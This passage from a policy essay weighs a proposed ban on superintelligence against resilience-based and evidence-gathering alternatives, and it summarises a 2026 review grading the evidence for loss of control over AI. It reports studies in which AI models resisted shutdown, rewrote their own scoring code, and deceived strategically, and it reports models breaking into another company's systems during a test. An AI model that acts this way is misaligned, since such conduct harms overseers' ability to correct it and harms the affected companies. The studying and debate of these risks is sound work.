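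ITIF's other main argument is that a ban would weaken the United States without removing the danger, because China would continue developing AI and take the lead. President Donald Trump has argued similarly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". George W. Bush objected to the Kyoto Protocol partly because it exempted China, but the objection is stronger for AI. A country that cuts its emissions reduces climate damage at least slightly, whatever other countries do. But if one superintelligent system anywhere could cause a catastrophe, a ban in one country may not prevent it, because another country could still build the system.

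Supporters can reasonably reply that a race to build superintelligence is worth winning only if the winner can control what it builds, which is the point in dispute. They can also reply that if the United States is well ahead, as Trump says, an American pause would remove the leader that others are trying to catch and might allow time for a treaty. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls. Other governments showed some interest that September, when 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

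Even some people who fear superintelligence did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier asked the American and Chinese governments to make a deal that each could verify and enforce.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to a ban in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Society would then have time to respond to problems as they appear. They consider catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

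They prefer policies that improve resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments can, for instance, strengthen defences against the later stages of an attack, as email providers do by filtering out fraudulent messages regardless of who or what wrote them. Such defences are useful whether or not superintelligence is possible. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same few systems. Such a policy would also be hard to enforce as the same capabilities became cheaper to build.

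This is a good argument about misuse and accidents that a society can recover from. It is less convincing about the danger that most worries supporters of a ban, because resilience requires a society that still has enough control to recover. The 2026 incidents also expose a gap in the argument from slow adoption, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, before any customer had adopted them. METR's estimate weakens that argument less, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between how quickly AI improves and how quickly people adopt it.

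Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks and collect information on how people use AI and how it fails, rather than just wait. They disagree with the campaigners about which policies are sensible while the uncertainty lasts.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI can improve so quickly that they have to make decisions before much evidence about a new risk exists. Acting early may lead to unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. Nearly 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from people nominated by 30 countries, and it plays a role somewhat like that of the IPCC's assessments.

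Governments faced a similar dilemma over climate change in 1990, but on a longer timescale. The IPCC expected that it would take a decade or more to detect human-caused warming beyond doubt, and greenhouse gases would build up gradually in the meantime. An AI model's abilities can jump from one version to the next. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its critical threshold only 25 days after first suspecting it.

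The experts mention two ways to ease the dilemma. A government or company can decide beforehand what it will do if certain evidence appears, as AI companies do with capability thresholds. It can also require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Neither requires predicting when a danger will arrive, but both depend on tests that would reveal it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that governments need evidence, but argues that demanding too much of it leads them to systematically neglect some risks. AI companies choose what to disclose about their own models, and industry heavily influences research. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are familiar and easy to measure. Governments that wait for evidence from this process will probably learn least about the newest dangers.

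They also compare current calls for evidence-based policy with arguments over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. In both cases, companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation and protect their business. The history is accurate, but it doesn't show that every such demand is insincere. Tobacco and fossil fuels are memorable because the danger was real, and a fair comparison would also include warnings that proved wrong.

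Their practical proposal, that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, is more useful than the comparison. They list 15 aims for such rules, which might, for example, require companies to report serious incidents or let outsiders examine their models. These rules would cost far less than a ban, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect much the same information. A company that opposes regulation because the evidence is too weak would also find it hard to argue against collecting more.

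### Grading the evidence for loss of control

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* to try to measure how good the evidence was. They use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They concentrated on systems that seek power and resist correction, because losing control of these would be the hardest to recover from.

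No study could test for such a catastrophe directly, so the reviewers looked for eight properties that might contribute to one. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property. For each pair, three reviewers separately asked whether the study had measured the right thing and covered the property fully, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each answer reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and the majority decided.

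The reviewers then combined the scores by fixed rules. If any score was "insufficient", they classed the evidence as speculative, whatever the study had found. If at least two scores were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", they rated the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found evidence against it. They classed any other combination as weak evidence.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for and against | Grade |
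|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to reach a goal | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training rewards a model | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
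| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 and 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible |

The experiments show why the grades are so low. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into invented crises where they faced shutdown. The models did act to preserve themselves, but the scenario gave them no way to keep their goals without doing harm. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that offered more and more opportunities to cheat. A few models then rewrote the code that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further safety training did not eliminate it.

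By contrast, the best-designed study, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), found that leading models failed tests of situational awareness. Its result was the only one to earn a "highly" grade. No study earned a "reasonable" score for whether its findings would hold in the real world.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", and they stress that the phrase describes the evidence, not the probability of losing control. They do not combine the eight grades into an overall risk estimate because nobody has a tested model of how the properties would interact.

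The grades are rough. Almost 79% of the individual scores were "caution", and a study with three cautions automatically counts as weak evidence. All three reviewers agreed on 60% of the scores. Only strategic deception remained even weakly plausible under stricter scoring, while both strategic deception and agency became highly plausible under more generous scoring.

All three scorers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement. If that affected their grading, it presumably raised the grades, which makes the modest result easier to believe. They also chose studies partly for how influential the studies were, and striking positive results tend to attract the most attention.

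The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so its evidence was already old when it was published, and it omits the break-ins of 2026. Those break-ins happened on real companies' computers, which makes up for some of what the experiments lacked, although a break-in during a hacking test is still far from a system that permanently resists control.

The reviewers also think better evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to obtain. A responsible researcher cannot let a model escape to find out whether it can, so a government that insists on realistic evidence of a catastrophe may not get it in time. This limit is also a problem for the 2025 statement, since nobody could run a realistic test to prove that a superintelligent system was safe.

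### What Article 3.3 would require

Uuk and colleagues say that they were guided by the precautionary principle, in a version close to Article 3.3. A lack of scientific consensus, they write, "should not be used as a reason to postpone preventive measures" against irreversible harm. Their version replaces "full scientific certainty" with "consensus". Scientists can nearly all agree on something without being fully certain of it, so this version applies to dangers with a much weaker scientific basis. They left out the condition about cost, but they point out that a society would exhaust its resources if it tried to prevent every imaginable harm. They use plausibility to decide which harms deserve attention, a filter that Article 3.3 does not have.

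Article 3.3 covers only climate change. If a rule with the same wording applied to AI, the damage requirement would be the easiest to satisfy. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would be serious and irreversible. The rule would also cover serious harms that people can repair, such as an attack on a hospital network. Critics of a ban mostly accept that the feared outcome would be terrible, but they doubt that the threat is real.

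The uncertainty about superintelligence is deeper than it was about climate change in 1992. Scientists then knew that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet but disagreed about how much. They now disagree about whether anyone will build superintelligence soon, whether it would resist control and whether safeguards would work. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38%. The gap hardly closed, although the participants had months to persuade one another.

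Article 3.3 sets no minimum level of evidence, so the rule could apply even without agreed probabilities. The "plausible indications" that the International Court of Justice mentioned would probably be enough to require a government to investigate, but they seem a weak basis for imprisoning people who build AI. If the rule required "sufficient evidence" of a threat, as the small island states proposed in 1991, the review's grades would leave it open to dispute whether the evidence was sufficient, though the 2026 incidents strengthen the case for a threat.

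Governments already have several measures to choose from:

- **Collecting evidence:** companies report incidents and let outsiders test their models.
- **Safeguards:** companies control access to dangerous abilities and monitor their models.
- **Licensing:** a company needs approval before it develops or releases a model.
- **A pause or a ban:** nobody may develop certain systems for a time, or ever.

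Cost-effectiveness is the hardest part to apply because it requires a goal. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable chance of losing control of AI, so they cannot identify the cheapest way to reach it. If the goal is simply that nobody builds superintelligence, some kind of ban is probably necessary, but a ban on only the most dangerous research would cost less than one that also covers models already in use, which is a point in favour of Casar's narrower bill.

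Some figures exist for the cheaper measures. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, for example, needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. ITIF gives no figure for the medical or economic benefits lost under a ban, and the sponsors give none in their announcement.

The missing figure could decide whether a ban is worthwhile. Suppose a ban would remove the danger entirely. If the catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as the ban, the ban is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, which the AI specialists' estimate exceeds and the other forecasters' does not. If the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm, the ban is worthwhile on both estimates. If the ban would only halve the danger, perhaps because another country continues development, the required probability doubles in each case. For people who regard extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability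 is enough, but then Sunstein's objection applies again, because opponents can usually imagine a tiny chance that the ban leads to disaster too.

A government following this rule could not refuse to collect more evidence or adopt affordable safeguards merely because the existing evidence is weak. It could still reject a ban because of the medical benefits, the cost or the risk that China would take the lead, since Article 3.3 does not rule out any of these reasons. ITIF comes close to the excuse that the article does rule out when it calls the worst risks speculative, but it also makes arguments about cost and supports safety testing in the meantime.

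The article's call for comprehensive policies also counts against a ban in only one country, but it supports the international agreements that the bill would pursue. Uuk and colleagues reach a similarly moderate conclusion from their own version of the principle. They recommend sustained investment in testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and warn against both dismissal and "short-term alarm".
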